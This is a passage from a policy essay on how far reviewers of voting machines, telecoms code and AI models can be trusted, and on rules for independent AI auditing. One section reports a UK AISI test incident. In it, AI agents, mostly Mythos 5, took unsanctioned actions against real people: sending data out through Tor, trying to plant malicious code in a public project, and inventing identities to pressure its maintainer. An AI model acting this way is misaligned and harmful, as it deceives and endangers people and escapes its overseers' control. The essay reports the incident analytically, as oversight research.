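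MITRE rated each attack on how hard it was, how long it took, how easily officials would notice it and how many ballots it could affect. It concluded that five of Halderman's six scenarios would each affect only one device at a time and too few votes to matter. The sixth, the attack through the central computer, could spread in principle, but MITRE judged it infeasible because attackers would need access to Dominion software and hardware that election offices keep under control. MITRE states in a footnote that its assessment assumes "strict and effective controlled access".

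That assumption was wrong for at least one county. In early 2021, a year before MITRE began its analysis, insiders in Coffee County repeatedly gave outsiders access to the election equipment over several weeks. The outsiders copied the software and shared it with others. MITRE may not have known this, since the breach was discovered only through the lawsuit. By June 2023 the breach was public, and more than 25 specialists asked MITRE to withdraw the report.

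MITRE also relied on audits to catch tampering. Georgia's machines print a ballot with a barcode, which the scanners count, and a list of the voter's choices in plain text. Auditors count the text by hand, so they should notice if someone altered only the barcodes. Halderman replies that an attacker could alter both, so only the voter could spot the fraud. In a mock election he ran on secretly rigged machines, about 6% of participants reported an error. He is defending his own work, but a study commissioned by the Georgia Secretary of State's office found that 51% of the voters it observed barely glanced at their printed ballots.

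Halderman was no more neutral than MITRE, because the plaintiffs had picked him. The defendant, Georgia Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, said Halderman had found the flaws only because he had unusual access to the system, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports. Halderman answers that testers routinely get passwords and that an attacker could get around these anyway.

In June 2022, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body responsible for protecting election systems, confirmed Halderman's findings in a review that neither side had paid for. CISA listed nine flaws and advised states to reduce the risk "as soon as possible". Dominion wrote a software update, although its own reviewer had called the attacks infeasible. Georgia decided to wait until after the 2024 election to install the update.

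Georgia Secretary of State Raffensperger claimed much more for MITRE's report than MITRE had. In *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023), he said the report showed that "voting machines do not flip votes", and complained about "election deniers". MITRE could not have shown that machines do not flip votes, because it never tested one and assumed that Halderman could make a machine change votes. His office also called the risks "theoretical and imaginary" in *Setting the Election Security Record Straight*.

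Halderman has never said that anyone used these flaws to steal an election, but according to ABC News' *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting system*, people who wanted to support Trump's fraud claims seized on his findings. A technical critic can thus become linked to a political side by admirers whose conclusions he rejects.

The court did not settle the argument either, because the judge ruled in 2025 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. She could not consider the merits, but she wrote that the plaintiffs had identified "substantial concerns" about the system's security. The Georgia Secretary of State (2025) called the ruling a "resounding vindication". State legislators seem to have taken the worry about ballot barcodes more seriously, since they passed a law in 2024 requiring the barcodes to be removed by July 2026.

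MITRE's review is the closest of the four to Katie Moussouris's appraisal of the Fable 5 flaw. In both cases a company asked an outsider to judge somebody else's demonstration from a document, and the outsider accepted that the demonstration worked but thought it mattered little. MITRE's report shows how an honest appraisal of this kind can go wrong because of an assumption about the world outside the laboratory. It also shows the value of writing that assumption down. Critics could attack the verdict because MITRE had named its client, admitted what it lacked and stated the condition on which the verdict depended.

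### The British centre that examined Huawei's code

On paper, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) looks the least independent of the four. It opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between the British government and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It looked for weaknesses in Huawei equipment used in British networks. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, so the obvious fear was that staff paid by Huawei would go easy on its products.

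The government left Huawei with the bill but took over most of the decisions that could shape a verdict. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* describes the arrangements:

- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products the centre examined and led the appointment of its senior staff.
- Permanent staff had to pass the same level of security vetting as members of the intelligence services.
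- The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if the members disagreed.
- Accountants from Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the government paid for that audit.

In 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. The law firm Skadden (2019) considered this the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any government up to then. Li and Soo of the South China Morning Post reported that the board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. In 2021 the board found no overall improvement, although Huawei had repaired every individual vulnerability the centre reported in 2020. All the board's members, including the Huawei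 executives, agreed to the 2021 report.

Reviewers funded by a company criticised it publicly for years. This is some evidence that payment matters less when the payer doesn't choose the questions or the senior staff. The Gujarat pollution reform could not separate the effect of who pays from the effect of who chooses. A single centre cannot do so reliably either, because nobody knows what it would have reported if the government had funded it.

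The controls were not perfect. In 2020, Huawei was late delivering six of nine pieces of requested hardware, a problem the auditors had noted in previous years. The board was satisfied that the delays had not damaged the centre's independence. A contractual matter also limited which products the NCSC could pick, and the board objected, insisting that the NCSC must be able to choose freely. Outsiders could not inspect Huawei's code, so they had to trust the board's account of the centre's work.

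The board had also said that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. In a company statement, Huawei's chairman cited the 2019 report as proof that its equipment "has no backdoors". That went too far, because the board's finding covered only known defects and did not rule out hidden access. American officials who distrusted Huawei could also cite the report, since badly written software gives any attacker more ways in.

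American trade policy did more to change Britain's policy on Huawei than the reviewers' finding that the company's software was poor. In January 2020 the government still planned to manage the risk from Huawei, partly through the centre's work. In May the United States tightened its sanctions on the company, and the NCSC worried that it could no longer give enough assurance about some products. In July the NCSC advised operators to stop buying those products, and the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

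### What the four cases have in common

| Review | Commissioner | Source of doubt | Could outsiders check it? | Did the verdict suit that side? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2016 | The DNC | The client was a party's governing body | Partly; other firms studied the malware and the FBI had copies of the drives | Yes | Intelligence agencies and a bipartisan Senate inquiry agreed on who broke in |
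| Cyber Ninjas, 2021 | Republicans in the Arizona Senate | The commissioner's party had lost the election | Only later, when analysts said nobody could repeat the count | No on the winner; yes on alleged irregularities | The official count and earlier audits |
| MITRE, 2022 | Dominion | The client made the machines | They could check the reasoning once a judge unsealed the report in 2023 | Yes | CISA confirmed the flaws; how easily attackers could use them is still disputed |
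| HCSEC, from 2010 | Huawei and the British government | Huawei owned the centre and funded it | No; they relied on the official board and its auditors | No on quality; yes on state interference | Both sides accepted the findings on quality; US sanctions changed the policy |

An interested party helped commission each of the four reviews, so that alone can't explain why opponents accepted some and rejected others. CrowdStrike's main finding persuaded senators from the party its client opposed. Huawei's executives put their names to criticism of their own company. MITRE's critics wanted it to withdraw its report. Maricopa County welcomed the Cyber Ninjas result because it suited the county. That acceptance counts for less, since the county presumably wouldn't have welcomed the opposite result.

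In the two cases where the review gained real acceptance, someone outside the client's control had access to the underlying evidence. The intelligence agencies had their own sources on Russia, and the NCSC chose what the Banbury centre examined. People from opposing sides then agreed on a single text, in the Senate committee and, every year, on the Huawei board. Officials who have endorsed a finding cannot easily dismiss it later as the other side's propaganda.

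Outside confirmation did not always bring acceptance. Georgia's officials kept calling the risks imaginary even after CISA had confirmed Halderman's technical findings. They were fighting a lawsuit and had to run an election on machines they had already bought. Confirmation was also more useful for establishing what happened than for judging how much it mattered. CISA's check of the flaws could not show how well Georgia's 159 counties guarded their equipment.

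A finding against the client did not guarantee that a review was good. The Huawei centre and Cyber Ninjas, which worked in Arizona, both reported findings that went against their clients, but the centre's work was careful, while nobody could repeat Cyber Ninjas' count. CrowdStrike's findings suited its client and held up. Readers who judged reviewers only by whether they had found against their clients would have trusted Cyber Ninjas over CrowdStrike.

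Four cases cannot prove a rule about which reviews will be accepted. If ten features of a review were each present or absent in each case by coin toss, the chance that at least one would match the pattern of acceptance perfectly is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. Two of the four cases count as accepted here, but a stricter reader might count only the Huawei centre, since politicians are still arguing about Russia's motives in 2016.

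These cases are also famous because people fought over them. Thousands of security reviews for clients with a stake in the result presumably end in quiet repairs that nobody writes about. It is also uncertain whether working together led opponents to agree. They may have signed joint findings because the evidence was already overwhelming. If so, putting them on a committee with weak evidence would only have produced two separate reports.

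The Senate committee endorsed CrowdStrike's finding about the DNC break-in nearly four years after the company announced it. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so officials had to act long before any comparable inquiry could have reported.

### What reviewers risk

Chris Krebs, who praised Moussouris in June 2026, became head of CISA in November 2018 as a Trump appointee. After the 2020 election, Krebs released a statement that, according to the digital-rights group EFF, called it "the most secure in American history", and Trump fired him for it the same month.

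Krebs's agency had helped protect the election, so he was not an outside reviewer and had a reason to say it had gone well. But he was contradicting the president who had appointed him, which makes his verdict more credible. Specialists who had spent decades criticising voting machines supported his main point that November, in *Scientists say no credible evidence of computer fraud in the 2020 election* (2020). Their claim was narrower than his, since an election can be free of detected fraud without being the most secure ever.

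On April 9, 2025, more than four years later, Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to revoke any security clearance Krebs held and to review his conduct in government, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* (2025). He also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne, pending a review of whether those clearances were in the national interest. Trump's stated grounds were censorship, and he opened the memorandum by accusing "elitist leaders in Government" of having unlawfully suppressed speech.

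SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it would cooperate, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* (2025). But it also had federal contracts, and Krebs soon resigned, telling colleagues that "this is my fight, not the company's". The Record quotes an interview in which he said the government was "pulling its levers to punish dissent". Other specialists may conclude that an opinion can lose their employer business as well as lose them a job.

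There seems to be no direct evidence on whether such consequences change who agrees to review. The profession's response since then has been mixed. Uren (2025) discussed the memorandum under the heading "Trump vs. Krebs and the Sound of Silence", a complaint about how little the industry had said. Yet 14 months later nearly 150 security leaders openly opposed the Fable order, and Moussouris signed a full appraisal. But signing a long list is much safer than being the only named reviewer, and Moussouris runs her own firm. An employee of a large government contractor might have needed permission, which the employer would have had good reason to refuse.

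If cautious people drop out, the reviewers who remain may be more partisan than their profession as a whole. If two of ten specialists lean towards calling flaws minor, as in the earlier examples, and four of the eight neutral ones decline to review, the share who lean that way rises from 20% to 33%. A "minor" verdict from a randomly chosen volunteer would then be right 73% of the time, down from 76%. That drop is small, but the public would also see more reviewers with known political quarrels, and might lower its trust in all of them by more than three percentage points.

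Fear could do more harm by distorting the verdicts of reviewers who still take part. Suppose that in half of cases, a nervous reviewer calls a flaw "serious" regardless of the evidence because the government has already done so. A flaw that a neutral reviewer calls serious has an 11% chance of being minor, compared with 38% for the nervous reviewer. A government that punishes unwelcome findings therefore makes welcome ones less believable, even when they are true.

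## Whether a government body can be the neutral reviewer

Government evaluators avoid some of the pressures on private reviewers. Taxpayers fund both CAISI and UK AISI, so neither needs a lab's fee to stay open. A government can also show its testers classified intelligence, such as who is trying to obtain models like Mythos. That matters in a case like Fable 5, where the White House said the specifics of the jailbreak were classified. Government testers also have a public mandate, whereas Katie Moussouris, who said she took no fee, was working at Anthropic's request, and her published appraisal covered a single paper.

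A government body's public mandate is also its weak point, because testers who answer to a president or minister may find it hard to contradict that leader, especially one who has already quarrelled with the lab whose model they are testing.

### How CAISI and UK AISI work

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and purpose "under the direction of President Trump", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later he signed the export controls on Fable on national security grounds.

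CAISI has a stake in the success of American AI. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it. Three are spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI and tracking competition with China. The other two concern the security of American AI. In the Fable dispute, this mandate would have given CAISI a reason to call the flaw minor and keep an American product on sale, while loyalty to the White House would have given it a reason to do the opposite.

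UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister. Its remit has also changed with politics. The government originally justified the institute by citing harms such as biased advice from chatbots, cyberattacks and chemical weapons. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would not work on bias.

Both bodies mostly depend on labs to give them access. Emma Hatheway points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that CAISI works through voluntary agreements, which by May covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a description that fits poorly with being an independent examiner. UK AISI has similar voluntary arrangements with several of the same companies. As a trusted partner, it can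 switch off a model's safeguard classifiers to measure what the model can do without them.

The labs also supply resources. On June 30, the day the government lifted its controls, Anthropic promised official testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, a "significant compute allocation" and staff to work alongside them. This would improve the tests, and testers short of computing power would have little reason to refuse. But a body that comes to rely on a lab's machines and engineers has something to lose if the lab provides less, even though the lab pays it no fee.

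UK AISI publishes a good deal, including its testing software, Inspect, which anyone can use, and findings unfavorable to its partners. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. AISI is evidently able to publish such findings even though its access is voluntary, but outsiders can't tell whether it has withheld others. CAISI and UK AISI have also produced several joint assessments, covering both American and Chinese models.

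### Who decided on the Fable 5 order

Senior politicians and White House staff seem to have driven the order. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive took his concerns to White House officials, the president agreed, and his team imposed the restrictions. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a small circle with influence over AI policy, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was holding his own technical meetings and had clashed with Bessent.

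These people were not all hostile to Anthropic. Wiles had earlier helped to reopen communication with the company, after Bessent raised concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. As Treasury secretary, Bessent also had a formal reason to be involved, because on June 2 Trump had signed an executive order telling the Treasury, Defense and Commerce secretaries to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

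The benchmarks were due within 60 days, and the Fable order came after ten. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) concludes that they were almost certainly unfinished. It quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that the Fable order was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Nobody has published a CAISI assessment of Amazon's technique that predates the order.

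The administration had also considered export controls before there was a jailbreak to assess. Axios reported that officials first threatened Anthropic with them about two weeks earlier, over Mythos access by a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This doesn't make the later order wrong, since officials could reasonably have worried about both the access and the jailbreak, but it suggests that a careful report on Amazon's technique would have settled only part of the argument.

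The administration's defenders say Anthropic had fair warning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who say the government had told the company that this release would be the first test case for the June 2 order. A technology policy expert told Fox Business that companies that lead the conversation on safety and then seem reluctant to address a concern should expect a tough response. This has some logic as a way to make companies cooperate, but it also means that a company's manner, which a technical evaluator has no special expertise in judging, could affect the decision as much as the flaw.

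The episode therefore suggests that the executive could act without consulting CAISI's testers, but it is poor evidence that they sided with the president in his quarrel. Even a perfectly neutral official evaluator would give little protection against a political decision if nobody had to wait for its findings.

CAISI later tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, praised both the old and the new ones. By the end of June, the Commerce Department was about to lift the controls and needed a reason, so praise for the new safeguards suited it. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI's testers were also willing to tell their superiors something unwelcome, that the old safeguards were good.

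Anthropic says it trained the new classifier while "working closely with the government", but doesn't say which agency helped. If CAISI's staff advised on the design, they were partly reviewing their own work when they tested it. The auditing standards described earlier treat this as a separate threat to independence, unrelated to politics.

### Three directors in four months

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it. The department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

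Mitchell points out that Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic, which was at odds with the administration, but doesn't report that he lost the job for this reason. There could be a good reason to pass over someone with his background, because a director judging his former employer's models may have old friends there or own shares in the company. Agencies usually make such a person sell the shares and stay out of certain cases, but Anthropic's models would be such a large part of CAISI's work that a director could hardly avoid them.

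Such a concern should have counted against Burns's time at OpenAI too. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is another possible explanation, but the department's account supports neither explanation. CAISI's staff could still have concluded that a connection to the wrong lab might keep them from being promoted.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), but when the department announced him as the "next Director" in April, it did not suggest that he would leave so soon. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former engineering dean at Purdue University, took over as acting head. The Senate had confirmed Raman for his NIST post in May (ANSI, 2026). He therefore has some standing of his own, but he is also an under secretary in the department that issued the Fable order.

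In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), the force's members include a senior official from the Defense Department, which had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A month earlier, Clayton told CNBC that pausing AI development was not a good strategy.

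Clayton's appointment weakens one of the main arguments for official review. Classified knowledge is valuable if testers can use it to check what politicians say about a model. Clayton now oversees the agencies that collect the intelligence and also leads the group that deals with the companies. If he says that secret evidence shows a model to be dangerous, or safe, a tester at CAISI may have no separate source to check his claim against.

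### Comparisons with Chinese models

CAISI's roles conflict most clearly when it compares American models with Chinese ones. Its 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, led to a dispute over whether the framing was political. One of CAISI's listed aims is to encourage other countries to adopt American AI, and a poor result for a Chinese rival serves that aim. The measurements could still be right even if the framing was political, since framing depends more on which models the testers compare, which risks they measure and what the summary puts first.

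A government reviewer can give accurate results a political slant. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An official could truthfully write that Chinese models were still behind, to promote American AI, or that they were catching up, to argue for tighter controls. Readers who see both gaps don't have to rely on either description.

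UK AISI and CAISI also jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. British involvement makes that result somewhat harder to dismiss as promotion of American models. Separate tests would have been even more convincing, because a flaw in a shared set of tasks can mislead both bodies.

### UK AISI's own incident

In July 2026 UK AISI had to report on an incident in its own testing. It had been running a cybersecurity challenge on seven models, 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

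In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI says it has found no real-world harm from any of the attempts.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. These numbers are therefore a poor measure of how much more likely Mythos is to misbehave than Sol.

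The incident also does not prove that the June order was right. UK AISI had deliberately removed the protections that Fable's users face, whereas the June dispute was about whether Amazon had found a serious way past them.

UK AISI had an obvious interest in how it explained the incident. If the model was mainly to blame, the institute had made an important discovery, but if the test was, it had exposed strangers to dangerous agents. Its report leans towards blaming the model but makes some damaging admissions. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. The institute had not told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened, and had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It also reported that some agents misbehaved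 even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

These admissions make the account more believable, though the institute could hardly have kept the incident quiet, because GitHub and several outsiders already had the evidence in their own records.

UK AISI said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit evaluator, carry out an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. As the commissioner, the institute has the same control over the review's question and the reviewer's access that a lab usually has. METR is a sensible choice for its expertise, but it relies on Anthropic and OpenAI for early access to models, and both companies would benefit if it blamed the test. UK AISI's list of publications up to October 26 includes follow-ups on its security changes and on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack, but no review by METR.

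### What would make an official verdict more neutral

One common proposal is to give the head of the evaluator a fixed term. The head of GAO, the congressional audit office, has a 15-year term that only Congress can end early, which helps explain why both parties use GAO's reports. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but Presidents Clinton and Trump each fired a director before it ended. A fixed term gives little protection if the president can end it at any time, and in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from firing the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The same objection would probably apply to CAISI because it is an executive agency with one director.

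Congress could instead put the evaluator under its own control, as it did with GAO, or at least write CAISI's duties into law so that a commerce secretary could not redefine the agency with a press release. The law would also need a deadline for appointing a permanent director, because a department could otherwise leave an acting director in charge for years.

Published methods would help more quickly, provided the testers choose them before they see the result. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* argues that governments should agree in advance which harms concern them and which ways of detecting them are valid. The June 2 order partly did this by requiring a threshold, but it also classified the benchmarks. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a lab could train its model to pass a published test and an attacker could learn from the tasks. The scoring rule and the threshold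 are much less sensitive. If the administration had published those before June 9, Anthropic and its critics could have argued about whether Fable crossed the threshold instead of whether there was one.

Even with a duty to publish its findings, a government can hide an awkward result if nobody knows that it ran a test. Suppose the neutral reviewer from the earlier examples works for a government that releases only "serious" verdicts. If readers know that she tested a flaw and then hear nothing, they can infer that she called it minor, and the chance that it is minor rises from 50% to 82%. If they think there was only a 50% chance that she tested it, the chance that it is minor rises to only 61%. An official evaluator should therefore announce each test when it starts and give a date by which it will publish at least the verdict.

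The last safeguard is a parallel test by a second country. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and later that year they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. British testers have no part in an American president's feud with a company. But the British government has its own interest in good relations with Washington and investment from American labs, and the July incident shows that its testers make mistakes too.

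As written, the Fable order's licence requirement for foreign nationals would have covered the staff of UK AISI. The American government could therefore shut out the foreign testers best placed to check its decision, even unintentionally. An agreement on parallel testing would need a standing exemption for the partner's evaluators, and copies of the disputed version of the model that they could still run after the developer withdrew it from the market.

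Hatheway prefers reviewers outside government. She argues that a federal review run by intelligence officials and shaped by the companies would be no better than trusting the companies' executives, and that a review without consequences is not real oversight. She proposes a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and funding that doesn't depend on industry. Such institutes would be freer to contradict a president. They would still need access from the labs and, in cases like Fable, a government willing to show them its evidence. A law could require labs to grant access, but no government is likely to give up control over its evidence.

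## Rules for commissioning and publishing a review that opponents can accept

A lab's opponents have reason to doubt a reviewer the lab picked, and the lab has reason to doubt one picked by a hostile government. The two sides may still be able to agree on a procedure, especially before either knows what a review will find. Lawmakers, industry bodies and researchers have written many rules for outside reviews since 2025, but most deal with money, access and secrecy, and hardly any with politics.

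### Politics in the current rules

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that auditors should be "free from commercial or political influence", but the safeguards they list are mostly about money and jobs. They recommend that auditors disclose financial and advisory ties and wait before moving between a lab and an audit firm, and that those who lead an audit own no shares in the lab. They also suggest a public register of auditors' affiliations, but don't say whether political parties count as affiliations.

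Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, acknowledge the gap more openly. They think disclosure and recusal can manage a financial conflict, but call political and ideological conflicts "harder to identify and contain" and leave the remedy to future research. They do define neutrality, which allows an evaluator to hold values and views about AI as long as these do not decide the findings in advance.

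| Text | Force | Reviewer's politics | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Named as a threat, with no specific remedy | Disclosure of financial and advisory ties |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Proposal | Named as a conflict, left to research | Neutrality as a professional duty |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Industry guidance | Not mentioned | Independence of judgement |
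| AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum | Voluntary standard | Not among the reported terms | Disclosure of conflicts, including financial dependence |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Not in the rule on outside evaluators | "Adequately qualified" and independent evaluators |
| California SB 813 | Law; labs need not use it | Not among the reported criteria | Expertise, independence and documented methods |
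| California AB 1405 | Law | Not among the reported terms | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; yearly audits from 2028 | Not among the reported criteria | Competence and financial independence |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, unenforceable | Not among the reported terms | An outside auditor |

Someone who objects to a reviewer's political party therefore has no procedure to follow and no standard of proof to meet. Unnamed officials made the administration's complaint about Katie Moussouris public by talking to reporters, and these rules would have given the administration no better way to raise it.

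The word "independence" settles little on its own, because its meaning can differ from text to text. In June 2026, the European Commission was still inviting experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, proposes that evaluators at least signal "any potential conflicts of interest". A cautious evaluator might read that as covering political ties, but others might not.

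### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

Most of the rules let the lab choose its reviewer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Illinois law, which requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party" for an audit. The developer apparently hires its own auditor, who must be financially independent of it. California's SB 813 lets evaluators earn a designation from a state agency, but it doesn't require labs to use any evaluator, designated or not.

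Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee, rather than the lab, choose the evaluator. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the committee would have fixed terms and recusal rules. The lab could challenge the committee's choice only for "a documented conflict or qualification gap". That standard would also be useful in a political dispute, because an unsupported claim that the evaluator is partisan would not meet it.

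Under all the proposals, a reviewer's fee must never depend on the verdict. Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, since an auditor may still hope for more work. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, suggests that labs pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. The Forum is the labs' own association, so somebody else would have to pick the reviewers. Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fund, with a protected reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto.

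Industry and its critics differ most over how much access reviewers should have. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' association, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" (*Third-Party Assessments*, 2025). Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them the same access as employees who do similar work, with a stated reason for every refusal. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor should treat a refusal without good cause as evidence against the company. Most evaluators could not risk this at present, because a lab can stop inviting them.

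The Forum's report also contains no right to publish. Charnock and colleagues would let the lab redact sensitive details but give the evaluator control of the text. The evaluator would also tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would accept a summary written by the company if the auditor attests that it is fair. Charnock and colleagues' arrangement seems better for a disputed flaw, because an opponent who distrusts the lab will not want to start with the lab's summary.

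The White House Accord, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. None of those elements gives a lab's critics a say in choosing the auditor, and the lab's relations with the White House could easily affect the choice.

Kalkar and colleagues describe two bills in Congress that would give the federal government a formal role in licensing evaluators. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department would assess large developers every six months. Under a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, CAISI would issue most of the licences. Either bill would let the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable order, control who was eligible to review a similar dispute, directly or through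 CAISI. As one protection, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members of whatever body oversees the auditors.

### What medical journals ask

Medical journals have a ready-made disclosure form, written by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Authors first list all support for the work itself, with no time limit. They then disclose any ties from the past 36 months in a dozen categories, including grants, consulting fees, payment for expert testimony, patents, shares, and leadership roles, "paid or unpaid", in a board, society, committee or advocacy group. The last category covers any other financial or non-financial interests.

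According to the form, disclosing a tie does not necessarily indicate a bias, and authors should list anything they are unsure about. In its wider recommendations to journals, the committee recognises that intellectual beliefs and personal rivalries can also create conflicts. The form has no line for an author's vote or party membership. A position in a party would probably go under leadership roles, and campaigning for a particular policy might go under other interests.

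This is a good starting point for security reviews because it mainly covers what people have done. It would have revealed Moussouris's ownership of Luta Security and her seat on a Commerce Department committee. It might have missed her years of opposition to export controls on security tools, which better predicted her verdict. A security version would need a line for earlier public positions on the question under review, which the National Academies already require their committee members to disclose.

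The form also relies on authors to answer honestly, and it leaves readers to decide how much each tie matters. The disclosure experiments showed that readers often judge this badly.

### When companies chose reviewers for their politics

Technology companies have sometimes treated a reviewer's politics as a qualification. In May 2018, facing complaints from the left that it tolerated discrimination and from the right that it suppressed conservatives, Facebook announced two reviews. Laura Murphy, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office in Washington, would lead a civil rights audit of the platform. Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator from Arizona, would examine the complaints of bias against conservatives with a team from the law firm Covington & Burling.

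Kyl's team interviewed 133 conservative politicians, organisations and users for its interim report, published in August 2019. The report grouped their complaints and listed changes Facebook had made, but it did not test whether Facebook's systems treated conservatives worse. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called the exercise "a smokescreen disguised as a solution" and said a real audit would give a trusted third party access to the company's algorithm and key documents.

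Kyl's Republican record was about as strong as Facebook could have asked for, but it did not satisfy Hawley. Hawley objected to the review's limited access, which Kyl's party affiliation could not make up for. Hawley was a persistent critic of the company and might have rejected a better report too, but his objection was sound, because interviews can establish what people believe about a moderation system but not how it works.

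Murphy published her final report in July 2020, after two years and two interim updates. She credited Facebook with some progress but called several of its decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights", including leaving up posts by Trump. Publicly criticising the company that had chosen her made her harder to dismiss as its friend. But it gave conservatives who thought Facebook was already too hard on Trump no reason to see her as more neutral.

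Kyl and Murphy had different questions, spoke to different people and never had to agree on a joint text, so their two reviews did not amount to a panel drawn from opposing sides. Each side got a report on its own grievances, and Facebook was the only party that dealt with both. If both reviewers had examined the same sample of moderation decisions, their agreement would have been informative, and so would a precise account of their disagreements.

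Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, went further in August 2025. Its chatbot had falsely linked Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, to the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He sued for defamation, and under the settlement he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, he and Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company had made "tremendous strides" since it began working with him.

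Starbuck knew about one failure firsthand, as its victim. But he was an adviser, not a reviewer, and he got the role by settling a lawsuit against Meta. The company did not announce a method, a published report or an adviser from the left. The appointment may well have improved Meta's relations with conservatives, but it gave everyone else little basis for judging whether the chatbot had become less biased or only biased in a different direction.

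### Options for handling a political link

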